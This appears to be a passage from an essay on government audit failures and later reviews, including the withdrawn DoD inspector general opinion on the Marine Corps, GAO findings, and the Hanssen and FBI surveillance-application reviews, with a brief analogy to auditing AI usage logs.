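*Withdrawal of DoD Inspector General Report No. DODIG-2014-028* (Blair, 2015) gives the official reason for withdrawing the report. The US Treasury keeps suspense accounts, which temporarily hold transactions that it cannot match to an approved budget. The auditors had assumed that these accounts did not matter much to the Marine Corps. During a later audit, they found Marine Corps transactions in them, mixed with those of the rest of the Defense Department. Nobody could tell how many belonged to the Marine Corps or whether the amounts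 were material. The equivalent error in an audit of AI usage logs would be to overestimate the logs' coverage.

*DOD Financial Management* (2015), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that about half of the reported activity came from computer systems other than payroll that fed data into the main accounts. The inspector general's office had reported weaknesses in these data transfers in both previous audits, but in 2012 it did not test them enough to know whether the data were complete.

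Emails in the audit files showed that the audit team did not think it had enough evidence for a clean opinion. Managers in the inspector general's office told the team that the Marine Corps had "earned" one and that the team should update its files to support it. The files contained no explanation of the managers' reasoning. The inspector general disputed many of the GAO's findings but accepted its recommendations, including a formal process for settling such disagreements. The office never reissued the opinion.

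If the GAO is right, the opinion was not supported by enough evidence even before anyone looked in the suspense accounts. A reader in 2013 could not have known this, because the published opinion did not mention that the people who did the work disagreed with it.

### Why the later reviews succeeded

Inspectors general deserve credit for exposing many of these failures. They documented the FBI's neglect of its audit trails and the errors in its surveillance applications. They also showed how the SEC missed Madoff's fraud and how often airport screeners missed hidden weapons. Two inspectors general withdrew their own offices' reports.

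Reviewers could establish much more when they had access to internal records and people. For the Hanssen review, the inspector general's team read more than 368,000 pages from five agencies and interviewed over 200 people, including Hanssen. The 1987 task force could not even establish who had seen two files. The GAO learned of the dispute over the Marine Corps opinion by reading the auditors' emails, and nobody could have reconstructed it from the accounts alone.

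Independence helped, but formal independence was not enough. The Defense Department's inspector general was independent of the Marine Corps and still approved accounts that its own team doubted. The GAO was in a different branch of government and had no earlier opinion to defend. The FEMA review needed a similar separation within a single office, because the office's acting head had helped create the problem.

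The results of the audit of surveillance applications also depended heavily on its method. The auditors checked whether the file contained a document supporting each statement, a test that left little room for interpretation. They judged the file as they found it, whereas earlier reviewers had let agents look for missing documents first. The earlier reviewers recorded about nine problems per application, compared with about 20 in the inspector general's audit. The two figures are not fully comparable, and many of the 20 turned out to have support elsewhere. But the earlier reviewers had found problems in 39 of 42 applications, and the FBI could have discovered the pattern years earlier by adding up the results it already had.

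The inspector general also knew that Hanssen was a spy before anyone examined his searches, which makes it easier to see what an audit should have noticed. Most of the other reviews began with a specific suspicion or complaint as well, so they cannot show how often an inspector general's clean report is wrong. The surveillance audit comes closest to a wider test, because Horowitz looked beyond the case that had caused the scandal. Supervisors were supposed to have certified the Woods file for each of the 29 applications, but none of the applications met the FBI's rules.
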